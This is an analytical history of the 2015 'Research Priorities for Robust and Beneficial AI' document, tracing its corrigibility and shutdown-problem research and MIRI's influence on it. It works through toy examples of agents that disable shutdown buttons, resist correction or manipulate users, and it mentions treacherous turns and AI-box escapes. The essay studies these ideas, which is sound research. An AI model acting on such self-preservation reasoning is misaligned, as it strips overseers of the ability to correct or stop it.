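All of this assumes a machine that gives up control as designed. A car hands over too late because its designers misjudged the driver or the road, and it gains nothing by keeping control. In the document's long-term half, control can fail even when the person is alert and can reach the off switch, because the system's goal gives it a reason to stop that person from using it. The definition of control stays the same, but the research moves from handover design to the agent's incentives, which better alarms and dashboards don't address.

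Suppose a company asks an agent to complete a ten-day experiment. If someone switches it off on day three, the experiment fails. An agent that picks whatever actions make success most likely has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. It has the same reason to avoid being reassigned to other work. Staying switched on is an instrumental subgoal because it is useful for almost any task.

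Acquiring resources is useful for many tasks. The document also lists information, safety from disruption and freedom of action as useful. It takes the term "stabilization" from a 1995 paper by Kristian Hammond and colleagues, for cases where an agent's actions make its surroundings suit it better over time. A cook does this harmlessly by always returning the knives to the same drawer, but a powerful agent that did it thoroughly might treat people as a source of disorder.

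Russell, Dewey and Tegmark made the argument conditional on a system choosing the actions that best complete a task, and they said only that such a system would "often" be subject to these effects. A program that predicts the next word of a text does not obviously meet the condition, while one trained to finish long tasks comes closer.

The document suggests several ways to weaken these subgoals. One is to study agents that care much less about later rewards than earlier ones. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point a year forever, or spend the first year gathering resources and then earn 2 points a year. If each year's points count γ times as much as the previous year's, the first plan is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the second 2γ/(1 − γ), so gathering resources is better whenever γ is above one half. At γ = 0.9, the plans are worth 10 and 18. At γ = 0.4, they are worth about 1.67 and 1.33, so the agent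 starts its task right away. But an agent this impatient is a poor choice for any job whose benefits take years to arrive.

Another option is to give the agent "domestic" goals, Bostrom's term for goals of limited scope. An agent whose goal concerns one factory has less reason to interfere with the rest of the world than one whose goal is to maximise something everywhere. Limiting the quantity is not enough. Suppose an agent has to make exactly 100 paperclips and is 99% sure that it has done so. If it maximises the probability of success, it can still gain up to one percentage point by recounting, buying better scanners and guarding the box. The goal also has to limit effort and side effects, which is harder to specify.

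The document also suggested experiments on simple systems that display these subgoals. Researchers have since tested whether language models avoid shutdown, and the results vary by model and instructions.

### The shutdown button

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used the word "corrigible" for systems that do not resist being shut down, repurposed or substantially changed. They cited *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which MIRI had released in October 2014 (MIRI, *New paper*, 2014). *Corrigibility* defines the term more broadly. Such a system must tolerate correction and preferably help with it, must not try to deceive or manipulate its programmers, must repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including in any new agents it builds. Nayebi (2026) explains that this aim is appealing because designers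 do not have to specify everything people value if they can still correct what they got wrong.

Soares and colleagues studied a simplified version of the problem, in which an agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. They wanted a case simple enough to analyze mathematically, and did not expect anyone to use their formulas to build shutdown buttons for real machines.

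In an example with invented numbers, the agent gets a utility of 10 from running normally and 0 from being shut down. There is a 0.3 chance that the programmers will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button reduces the agent's utility by 1.

- If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.
- If it disables the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9.

So it disables the button. A simple correction is to credit the agent with 10 when it shuts down, the same amount it would have earned by running. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 = 10, while disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent no longer has a motive to interfere. This approach, which Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed in 2010, is called utility indifference because the agent does equally well whether it shuts down or keeps running.

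The credit has to be about right. Suppose the agent can also press the button itself, again at a cost of 1.

| Value of being shut down | Leave the button alone | Disable it | Press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 19 |

With a credit of 20, the agent presses its own button. Soares and colleagues warned that if it couldn't reach the button, it might do something alarming to make the programmers press it. They proved in general that too low a credit gives an agent a reason to prevent shutdown, and too high a credit gives it a reason to cause shutdown. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone if the credit is between about 6.7 and 11.4. The range is this wide only because interfering lowers the agent's utility by 1. If interfering lowered it by 0.01, the credit would have to be between 9.97 and 10.01.

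Soares and colleagues rejected two apparently easier solutions. The first was to penalise an agent for deceiving people or blocking the button, but the agent would still benefit from finding a form of interference that the penalty didn't cover. They compared the penalty to fitting a cooling element to a toaster that burns the bread. The second was to make the agent uncertain about its goal and let it learn from people. But if designers told it to maximise people's inner satisfaction, it might learn which drugs satisfy people most and resist anyone who tried to stop it handing them out.

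### When indifference fails

The correction also removes any motive to keep the button working. Suppose a wire in the button comes loose, and the agent would lose 0.5 by repairing it. If it leaves the button broken, it runs normally and gets 10. If it repairs the button, it gets 9.5 whether or not the programmers press it, so it doesn't make the repair. For the same reason, it won't give up anything to put a working button in a new agent it builds.

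How the credit is calculated also matters. Ryan Carey, in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), examined a naive version that sets the credit to the reward the agent would expect once it has reached the point where people can press the button. If passing this point leaves the agent with a reward of 8, whether or not the button is pressed, and a detour around it leaves 9, the agent takes the detour. The credit makes it indifferent to the button being pressed, but it still has a reason to avoid reaching the point where that can happen.

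Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, reviewed attempts to repair the idea. A later variant, causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building agents that resist it, but not to keep people properly informed. They concluded that no algorithm so far made a system accept correction across a range of plausible toy examples. In 2015, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark described work on corrigibility as apparently "tractable". That work has produced clearer definitions and a good understanding of why particular proposals fail, but this is less progress than their description suggested.

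Carey and Everitt give one of the clearer definitions. Their example is a chatbot built to keep people talking, which might steer a user away from ending the conversation or open a new window when told to stop. They set three conditions: the agent shuts down on request, it ensures the user asks for shutdown whenever continuing would be worse, and shutting it down never leaves the user worse off than a neutral baseline. The last condition rules out an agent that makes itself so indispensable that no sensible person would dare turn it off. They proved that an agent meeting all three has an expected benefit to the user of at least zero. Such an agent could still manipulate people into giving it more computing power while curing cancer.

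Russell and his Berkeley colleagues took a different approach, based on their game in which a robot learns what a human wants. In the summary given in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the robot treats an attempt to switch it off as evidence that being off is better. Suppose a robot estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Carrying out the plan regardless has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. If the owner knows which case is true and stops the bad plan, leaving the switch working has an expected value of 6. The robot therefore has an incentive to keep the switch working without anyone having to balance two payoffs.

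If the owner makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, leaving the switch working is worth 6(1 − e) − 4e, or 6 − 10e. This falls below 2 once the owner is wrong more than 40% of the time. If the robot is 95% sure that its plan is good, the threshold drops to 5%. A wrongly confident robot will therefore ignore a fairly reliable owner just when people most need the switch.

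*Absolutist AI* (2023) replaces balancing with absolute duties. The proposed agents would prefer to keep running, but they have a duty not to interfere with the shutdown button and another to obey it. Unlike a penalty, an absolute duty can't be outweighed by a large enough reward. But the designers still have to define interference, and an agent that would prefer to keep running benefits from any gap in the definition.

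*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires less of an agent than the 2015 document. The agent must only shut down on request in specified circumstances and not try to prevent such requests. The paper leaves repairing and preserving safety measures to the wider study of corrigibility. It also drops the 2015 rule against an agent causing its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may be right to encourage people to turn it off.

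## Which ideas came from MIRI and the forums?

### Counting the references

In 2015 a commenter in an online discussion attributed 19 of the 95 references (20%) in the January version of the priorities document to MIRI or to people who shared its premises. MIRI's staff or research associates had written eleven of them. The other eight, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, were mostly consistent with MIRI's views, and MIRI had cited them in its own work.

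All 19 are also in the published version, which has only 85 references. The long-term half cites 35 works that the short-term half does not, and the 19 make up more than half of these. Two of the other 16 are newspaper reports on Rutherford's and Woolley's mistaken predictions.

Several of the 19 are doubtful cases. The statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, 35 years before MIRI existed, so MIRI got this premise from him. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, examined the argument for an intelligence explosion in an academic journal in 2010. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, was a MIRI research associate, but he had his own approach and had published a critique of MIRI's as early as 2003. He wrote three of the 19 and commented on the draft, so his papers may have reached the document through him rather than through MIRI. Tegmark wrote one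 of the 19 himself.

A stricter rule would count only works that MIRI published or its staff helped write. That leaves eight: six technical reports, the paper on corrigibility, and a paper on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. Another commenter in 2015 counted only four MIRI papers, but six entries name MIRI as the publisher.

One could also argue for a higher figure. The mathematician Nik Weaver's paper on systems that verify their own soundness responds to MIRI's work. Daniel Hintze's undergraduate thesis compares decision theories that came from LessWrong, a forum Yudkowsky started in 2009. Roman Yampolskiy's paper on confining AI systems has "Leakproofing the Singularity" in its title.

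| What counts | Works | Share of all 85 | Share of the 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI published it or employed an author | 8 | 9% | 23% |
| The commenter's 19 | 19 | 22% | 54% |
| The 19 plus Weaver, Hintze and Yampolskiy | 22 | 26% | 63% |

Under any of these rules, MIRI's influence was small in the document as a whole but considerable in the long-term half. However, a citation shows only that the drafters knew a work and thought it useful to readers. They may have already had the idea or found it elsewhere. Counting citations also gives a newspaper report the same weight as a research agenda.

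The revision adds a little evidence. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark removed ten entries from the list between January and December, and none of the ten was among the 19. One was a website on probabilistic numerics, which the January version had cited alongside a MIRI report on logical uncertainty. The published version cites only the MIRI report for that topic.

### MIRI's technical agenda

MIRI began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Open Philanthropy, it spent several years explaining the risks of AI and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it changed its name and made technical research its main work.

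Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein published MIRI's research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, in late December 2014, a few weeks before the open letter. They asked how to build an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, how to specify good goals formally, and how to ensure that the agent cooperates while its programmers correct the mistakes that Soares and Fallenstein expected in any first version.

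The agenda covers six topics, and MIRI wrote a separate paper on each. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark cited the agenda and all six papers. They put the paper on self-modifying agents under verification, the one on corrigibility under control, and those on decision theory, logical uncertainty, realistic world models and value learning under validity. This topic-by-topic match is better evidence of borrowing than the total of 19.

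In March 2015, FLI also published *MIRI's New Technical Research Agenda* on its website. In it, Soares (2015) explained that MIRI chose problems that people could not leave to a future AI with human-level ability. Such an AI would have a reason to improve its own vision software, but it might never have a reason to fix its preferences if its designers had given it the wrong ones.

MIRI also wanted problems that researchers could work on immediately. The AI it was concerned about did not yet exist to be tested, so this meant working on theory, including solutions that would need unlimited computing power. Soares compared the work to Butler Lampson's simplified models of covert channels, hidden routes for leaking information. Lampson studied these channels two decades before anyone observed one in use.

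MIRI avoided crowded subjects. Soares gave the formal verification of near-future AI as an example, saying it already had plenty of funding. This helps explain why MIRI's papers are missing from the document's short-term half, which mostly covers subjects with an established literature.

### Where the ideas came from

MIRI's 2014 reports often covered subjects that had already been written about. Some of the ideas had been on forums for years, and others came from academia.

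The problem of trusting a successor is the idea most distinctive to MIRI. I. J. Good had already imagined machines designing better machines, but in 2013 Yudkowsky and Herreshoff identified the logical obstacle to this trust for agents that rely on proof.

Decision theory for correlated agents came from both the forums and academic researchers. In the summer of 2009, Yudkowsky and the computer engineer Wei Dai posted two theories on LessWrong about how an agent should choose when other agents can predict or copy its reasoning. The game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz had already, in 2004, studied programs that read each other's code. In 2013, Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass of Cornell developed a theory for players whose opponents may detect a change of strategy. The priorities document cites Tennenholtz, Halpern and Pass, and MIRI, but not the forum posts.

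Academics were also the first to publish on embedded agents. In 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring described agents that are part of the world they act in. LessWrong users discussed a closely related problem as "naturalized induction" from 2013, and Soares wrote MIRI's report in 2014.

In 2004, the philosopher Haim Gaifman proposed a way to handle logical uncertainty by assigning probabilities to arithmetical statements. Abram Demski, who later joined MIRI, published another in 2012. Neither proposal is in the document's reference list, so a reader could think that MIRI started work on the subject.

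Russell, Dewey and Tegmark took their statement of the value learning problem largely from MIRI and their suggested method from Russell's earlier work. They cited two MIRI reports on why aligning a powerful system's values is difficult, then recommended inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell had proposed in 1998, two years before MIRI was founded. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had raised the underlying worry in 1960, warning that people must be sure a machine's purpose is the one they really want. But Open Philanthropy credits MIRI with discussing the problem publicly and in depth by 2001, when very few others did. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark left out Dewey's own 2011 paper, *Learning What to Value*, on agents that are uncertain about their goals.

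Corrigibility is the clearest borrowing, since the document took both the word and the formulation from MIRI's October 2014 paper, which built on Armstrong's 2010 work. In 1951, Alan Turing had mentioned switching off the power as a way to keep machines subservient, but he did not consider a machine that had a reason to prevent it.

Methods for specifying goals indirectly came to the document through Bostrom's book, the only source it cites for them. The best-known is from Yudkowsky, who proposed in 2004 that an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, and act on that. Moral philosophers had long discussed the similar idea that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would advise.

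Academic research on containers began with Lampson's 1973 work on confining programs. Yudkowsky applied the idea of confinement to superintelligent machines in his 2002 "AI box" experiments, and Yampolskiy's 2012 paper combined the two lines of work.

| Idea | MIRI, its associates and the forums | Academic work | Wording in the published version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting successors | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013 | Good, 1965, on self-improving machines | "systems that modify, extend, or improve themselves, possibly many times in succession" |
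| Correlated agents | LessWrong posts, 2009 | Tennenholtz, 2004; Halpern and Pass, 2013 | "correlations between AI systems' behaviors and those of their environments" |
| Embedded reasoning | LessWrong posts, 2013; Soares, 2014 | Orseau and Ring, 2012 | "how agents that are embedded in their environments should reason" |
| Logical uncertainty | Demski, 2012; MIRI report, 2014 | Gaifman, 2004 | "uncertainty over logical consequences of beliefs" |
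| Value learning | Yudkowsky, 2001; Dewey, 2011 | Wiener, 1960; Russell, 1998 | "systems that can learn or acquire values at runtime" |
| Corrigibility | Armstrong, 2010; MIRI paper, 2014 | Turing, 1951, on switching off the power | "a system will not try to avoid being shut down or repurposed" |
| Indirect goals | Yudkowsky, 2004; Bostrom, 2014 | Moral philosophy | "methods for specifying goals indirectly" |
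| Containers | Yudkowsky, 2002 | Lampson, 1973; Yampolskiy, 2012 | "'containers' for AI systems" |

Horvitz and Russell developed one related topic, reasoning with limited computing power, without any input from MIRI. In most of the other cases, MIRI's contribution was to ask what an existing problem would mean for a machine far more capable than its designers. Only the problem of trusting successors and the formal study of corrigibility seem to have started with MIRI and its associates.

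### The longer survey

FLI's longer survey, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, contains much more of this material. It thanks Soares and MIRI for the technical agenda, and Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, for a list of possible research projects on strategy. It also thanks MIRIxOxford, a workshop that had analysed and expanded the agenda. On the strict rule, at least 21 of its 137 references (15%) are MIRI's, compared with 8 of 95 (8%) in the January version.

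The survey also keeps the vocabulary of MIRI, Bostrom and the forums. The main text of the priorities document uses none of these terms:

- *Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's name, from 2001, for an AI with goals that are good for people and that stay the same as it improves itself.
- The *Löbian obstacle* is the problem of trusting successors, which the priorities document describes without naming it.
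- An *ontological crisis* occurs when an AI's goal refers to something that turns out not to exist. In the survey's example, an AI has to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging church attendance, and then discovers that there are no souls.
- A *treacherous turn*, in Bostrom's book, is the point at which an AI that behaved well while it was weak becomes strong enough to stop. The survey's writers used the term for an earlier moment, when the AI first has the idea of deceiving people.
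- In the *AI box experiment*, a person pretends to be a confined AI and tries to persuade another person to release it.
- *Tripwires* are automatic alarms for detecting an escape.
- *Takeoff* is the transition from advanced AI to superintelligence.

The priorities document does not discuss ontological crises under any name, and neither version mentions an AI that deceives its operators.

The survey has five headings on containment: software containment, psychological containment, hardware containment, tripwires, and detecting intent to deceive. Its writers thought that being able to inspect an AI's reasoning might matter even more than containing the AI. They were also unconvinced that an AI would be safe just because people had built it to answer questions. Such an AI might seek more knowledge to improve its answers, and might shape those answers so that its users ran the experiments it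 needed.

Some of the additions came from outside MIRI. For example, the survey cites Szegedy's paper on adversarial examples and suggests studying how the instability it describes might affect reinforcement learning systems.

The forecasting chapter cites four of Muehlhauser's posts on MIRI's website, so it probably draws on his list. One project was to study which kinds of problem civilisations handle well. Another was to check whether early AI researchers had really expected human-level AI soon, since a 1973 survey suggested that perhaps only a few did. The writers also wanted to know which forecasting methods work best over ten years or more, and whether a large AI project could stay secret, as the Manhattan Project had.

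"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treated the speed of an AI takeoff as an open question and suggested comparing it with the agricultural and industrial revolutions. It also noted disagreement about what would happen if several projects reached a takeoff at the same time. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman had argued in 2013 that competition could make accidents more likely, because nobody would want to lose. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord of Oxford suggested in 2014 that a balance of power might be safer, since the projects could watch each other.

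The last chapter, on policy and collaboration, takes as its model the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on rules for research on recombinant DNA. It repeats the priorities document's checklist for judging policies, but applies it to the development of general AI. The survey also covers long-term questions about law and politics that the priorities document leaves out, including when states might ban or nationalise AI projects, what happens if one country restricts a technology and others do not, and whether some research should require security clearance.

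### Was MIRI's research worth pursuing?

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that future work could "extend or critique" approaches that groups such as MIRI had begun, but they did not say that MIRI was right. Commenters in 2015 interpreted this differently. One thought MIRI's ideas misguided but praised FLI for planning to fund practical research within the existing AI community. He said he would withdraw his praise if much of the money went to MIRI's mathematics. Others answered that FLI would not have cited MIRI so often if it thought the work a waste. FLI eventually funded 37 projects, including one of Fallenstein's at MIRI, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*.

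The most thorough outside assessment of MIRI's research came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy was considering a grant to MIRI of $1.5 million a year for two years. Dewey, by then a programme officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. Four technical advisers, seven professors of computer science and a graduate student also reviewed recent work that MIRI had chosen as its best.

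Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress and its agenda had little potential to reduce the risks relative to other research. It compared MIRI's total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It recommended $500,000 instead of a larger grant, partly to recognise MIRI's early work on value alignment and partly because it was unsure of its verdict.

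The reviewers' opinions are weaker evidence than they seem. MIRI had predicted that even good work would probably not impress the reviewers without far more discussion than they had time for. One of the papers did impress its outside reviewer. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these problems longest, was also the most optimistic about MIRI.

In 2017, Dewey published an assessment of the part of the agenda that MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which covers world models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and reasoning about successors. He estimated that a mature version of this work would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if little other safety research took place, and about a 10% chance given the alternatives.

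He gave three main reasons. First, he knew of no case in which a complete mathematical description of an ideal reasoner had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The closest precedent was AIXI, a definition of a perfect learner with unlimited computing power, which had inspired some researchers but hadn't solved their practical problems. Second, few AI researchers supported the work, even among those who took the risks seriously. Third, he thought it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and to act cautiously in unfamiliar situations.

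All four topics that Dewey doubted are in the document he had co-written two years earlier. This is not quite a reversal, since the document says only that solving such problems "may" make very capable systems more reliable, which is consistent with a 10% chance. He was more positive about value learning and corrigibility, which Russell's group at Berkeley had taken up. He did not want the rest of the work to stop, and because hardly anyone else would fund it, he thought MIRI should continue at about its existing size.

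Soares replied that MIRI did not expect each problem to correspond to a particular disaster. Any machine that reasons about the real world has to deal with logical uncertainty, so understanding it should help engineers see what the machine is doing. He worried about design choices that look minor at the time. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers were still dealing with the resulting security flaws more than forty years later.

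He also pointed to theory that had proved useful, such as Turing's work on computation and Claude Shannon's on information. He accepted that AIXI's influence had been limited, but thought this was because it mostly combined ideas researchers already used. These examples show that basic theory can be useful, but not that MIRI had found the right theory, which is what Dewey doubted.

One commenter objected to the comparison with training on human judgement, saying that this approach was mainly Christiano's and might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano answered that his proposals were concrete enough to criticise, since he was already writing code for them. He added that many of their difficulties would arise for MIRI too.

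In 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended $3.75 million for MIRI over three years, mainly because an outstanding machine learning researcher had reviewed its work on logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of MIRI's research, given most of its advisers' opinions and arguments, but now thought the research had "a nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. The strongest outside support for MIRI's mathematics therefore concerned logical uncertainty, one of the topics the priorities document had borrowed.

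Companies have since built very capable AI systems without MIRI's theories, which supports Dewey on one point. But MIRI claimed that such systems would be unsafe without a better understanding of how they reason. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence that current training leaves serious faults in AI systems, though nothing suggests that a theory of logical uncertainty would have prevented the break-ins.

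### MIRI turns to policy

MIRI later moved away from technical research. In January 2024, *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* explained that MIRI changed its priorities because it had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long period.

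In May, MIRI (2024) added technical governance research to the work it now ranked above technical alignment. Later that year, a member of MIRI's communications team said in a discussion started by Roko (2024) that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before".

MIRI decided that there was too little time to solve the problems it had chosen, and that the best use of its effort was to persuade governments to provide more time. It did not adopt its critics' view that it had chosen the wrong problems.

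## How was it made acceptable to academic AI researchers?

Before the open letter, mainstream computer scientists had paid limited attention to the risks of advanced AI, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). In notes of a February 2014 conversation with Russell, Open Philanthropy recorded that there was little research on these risks, and that CSER was trying to turn the subject from "abstract theorizing" into "genuine technical inquiry". Earlier workshops on human-level AI had discussed whether anyone could build it but neglected how good or bad the results might be.

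### A textbook author and a learned society

The January version has no byline and names its drafters only in a footnote. The published version lists Russell first, and the 2016 copy adds short biographies, which describe his book as "the standard text in the field".

Listing Russell first was useful because the best-known people worried about AI did not work on it. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) made this objection to Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates, then turned to the views of "actual AI researchers". The objection did not apply to Russell, who was an AI researcher, but it could more easily have been made against Tegmark, a physicist, or Dewey, whose fellowship was in machine superintelligence.

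The article appeared in *AI Magazine*, so it reached AAAI's members through their own society. In the printed letter, the four names after Russell's are Dietterich, Horvitz, Selman and Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at Padua and Harvard. All four had led AAAI or one of its panels or committees.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also linked their subject to respectable earlier work. They called their work "a natural continuation" of the AAAI panel and similar projects, and described those projects as "a significant expansion of the field of AI itself". On this account, a researcher who took up safety was still doing AI research rather than joining the field's critics.

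"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" quotes the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, along with its support for more research despite that skepticism. Sceptical readers would therefore find their own opinion in the document and see that people who shared it still wanted the work done.

The second precursor was Stanford's One Hundred Year Study, which proved to be an unreliable source of support. Its first report, in 2016, stated that superhuman robots were probably not possible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, published in IEEE Spectrum, Russell complained that the report gave no arguments or evidence for this claim. He suspected that the main reason was "tribalism", with researchers uniting to defend their field against what they took to be an attack.

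The document quoted Weld and Etzioni's 1994 warning that society would reject unsafe autonomous agents. The warning gave researchers who wanted people to use their systems a reason to care about safety, even if they thought superintelligence was a fantasy. It also showed that AI researchers had raised the subject themselves twenty years earlier. Both Weld and Etzioni signed the letter.

### Careful wording

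The four computer science headings came from engineering, so a researcher could regard an AI system that resists shutdown as another control problem. The long-term section on control opens with "It has been argued that", and Russell, Dewey and Tegmark used the phrase again to introduce resource acquisition. They credited these arguments to Bostrom and others without saying how far they agreed. They also credited "past and current projects" with highlighting research on superintelligence as potentially valuable.

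The words "extinction" and "existential" do not appear in the main text of either version. The only mention of a threat to humanity is in a quotation from Horvitz. The authors themselves wrote that resource acquisition "could lead to undesired consequences". The priorities document cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* but leaves out its example of an AI that turns the solar system, including the atoms in people's bodies, into computing hardware to evaluate the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical conjecture. GiveWell's overview repeats the example.

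The drawback of this restraint was that a reader could finish the document without learning how bad, or how likely, the authors thought the worst outcome might be.

### What changed between January and December

| Subject | January version | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Small technical improvements | "worth large sums of money" | "have significant economic value" |
| What AI could predict in markets | "agent actions" | "human and market behaviors" |
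| Liability for autonomous weapons | "be distributed" | "remain associated with specific human actors" |
| Whose preferences a system infers | An actor "assumed to be a reinforcement learner itself" | A "rational or nearly rational actor" |
| Why a literal translation of the law would work badly | People apply law flexibly | Adds that they have "background value systems that artificial agents may lack" |
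| Closing words | "aligned with human interests" | "a helpful step in the right direction" |

The most important change is in the conclusion, which became more defensive and more demanding. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote that people had called their agenda and the concerns behind it "anti-AI", and that they "vigorously contest this characterization". They also called it "the duty of AI researchers to ensure that the future impact is beneficial", whereas in January they had only called research toward that goal worthwhile.

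The January version's question about liability for weapons left open whether any particular person should answer for a weapon's actions, while the published question was worded on the assumption that somebody should. The new question about oppressors and terrorists suggests a similar shift. FLI published a second open letter, against offensive autonomous weapons, in the summer of 2015, between the two versions, and the revision probably reflects that campaign.

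The new description of inverse reinforcement learning corrects a technical mistake. The method needs an actor who already chooses well, but a reinforcement learner may still be finding out what earns a reward. For example, someone who has just moved to a town and tries a different road to work each day reveals little about which road she prefers. The addition about law is also an improvement, because it explains why writing rules down is not enough. People fill the gaps with values that a machine may not have.

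The authors cut the phrase "aligned with human interests" from the published version along with the rest of its sentence, most of which is also in the abstract. This probably wasn't a retreat from MIRI, whose research agenda was called *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, because the published version still cites that agenda and discusses aligning the values of powerful systems with ours. The quotation marks around "aligning" were also dropped, probably because of the magazine's house style rather than growing confidence in the term. The magazine dropped them around "algebra" and "containers" too, and the 2016 copy restores all three pairs.

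The remaining cuts were editorial. The passages on Bayesian quadrature and on semantic networks, which represent how concepts are related, were specialised suggestions that few readers would miss. The quadrature cut was a little careless, because the long-term half still refers to guarantees for machine learning as an area the authors had "highlighted", although they had removed the sentence that did so most directly. They cut none of the references linked to MIRI, so the revision did not make the document more acceptable by hiding where its ideas came from.

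### Headlines

Press coverage misrepresented the carefully worded letter from the first day. BBC News used the headline "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the letter had asked for more research. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) called this a "falsehood" and the letter "a pretty bloodless affair".

Krakovna told the magazine that FLI had wanted to present AI researchers as "a community of responsible people". Selman, who had contributed to both texts, said that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". He worried more about systems that reach ordinary goals in unexpected ways, such as a mortgage company's program that breaks privacy law by searching too deeply through an applicant's data. He thought a few people should study runaway self-improvement, much as a few physicists calculate the effects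 of a cosmic disaster.

When Musk announced his $10 million gift later that week, the article's writer added a correction saying he now thought he had "underplayed FLI's interest in taking immediate action related to superintelligence". He had read the letter and the priorities document and interviewed two people involved, but had come away with a milder impression of FLI's aims than he got from its largest donor.

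Bloomberg reported in February 2015 ("Is Elon Musk Right About AI? Researchers Don't Think So") that Tegmark had circulated the letter to find common ground between people who saw superintelligence as a serious threat to humanity and people like Etzioni, who felt that one-sided coverage had "impugned" the field. The breadth of the text was therefore at least partly deliberate.

### Researchers who signed and researchers who did not worry

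Bostrom and Yudkowsky signed because they feared that superintelligent machines could destroy humanity. Etzioni signed too, but he thought the popular dystopian vision of AI was wrong because it "equates intelligence with autonomy", as Marginal Revolution quoted him. By 2016 he and Russell were arguing in public, and Russell and Dafoe replied to him with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

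LeCun said at a symposium during the machine learning conference NIPS in December 2015 that AI would lack the drives that make people harm each other, and that he could see no reason to build in an instinct for self-preservation, according to Conn (2015) in *The AI Wars*. His view does not address the argument about shutdown in the document attached to the letter he had signed, because that argument does not depend on any such instinct.

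At the same symposium, Andrew Ng compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri. He said he was "glad" that others were studying the ethics of AI, but he did not want to spend his own time on it. He considered unemployment the biggest challenge. Shane Legg of DeepMind called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized", and argued that it was responsible to prepare early for such a large change. Gary Marcus of New York University added that better AI already raised problems of security and risk, even well short of human level. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had been more dismissive in November 2014, when he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI in the next few hundred years.

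Conn, writing for FLI, concluded that researchers now hardly disagreed about whether to work on safety, and differed mostly about when to start. That is a favourable interpretation of Ng's position, since he only approved of other people doing the work.

AAAI's leaders took a middle position. Two weeks after the letter, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) addressed fellow computer scientists in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a post on the blog of the Computing Community Consortium, which promotes computing research. In a fuller statement that October, *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015), they wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating a possible loss of control, although they judged the risks "very small and far in the future". They thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what was known about how computational complexity limits learning and reasoning.

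Dietterich and Horvitz put five nearer risks first, and these match the short-term half of the priorities document closely:

- Bugs in AI software correspond to verification.
- Cyberattacks correspond to security. Here they went further than the priorities document, since they warned that an attacker could change a system's behaviour by manipulating its training data.
- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice" corresponds to validity. Their example is a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as quickly as possible and drives at 125 miles per hour.
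- Shared autonomy corresponds to control. They cited airline accidents in which pilots misunderstood the situation when they took over from the autopilot.
- Effects on jobs and wealth correspond to the section on economics.

They had been the second and third people to sign the letter. In their article, they accepted nearly all of the short-term half and agreed that the long-term half deserved study, but thought the danger that motivated it was remote.

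### Who called it "anti-AI"?

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark did not say who had called their agenda "anti-AI". The closest match is Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. On 30 June 2015 he chaired a panel that included Russell and Soares. FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reported that he accused some panellists of advocating Luddism. During the discussion, Soares said of his own position, "The call to action is not, 'Stop doing AI.'"

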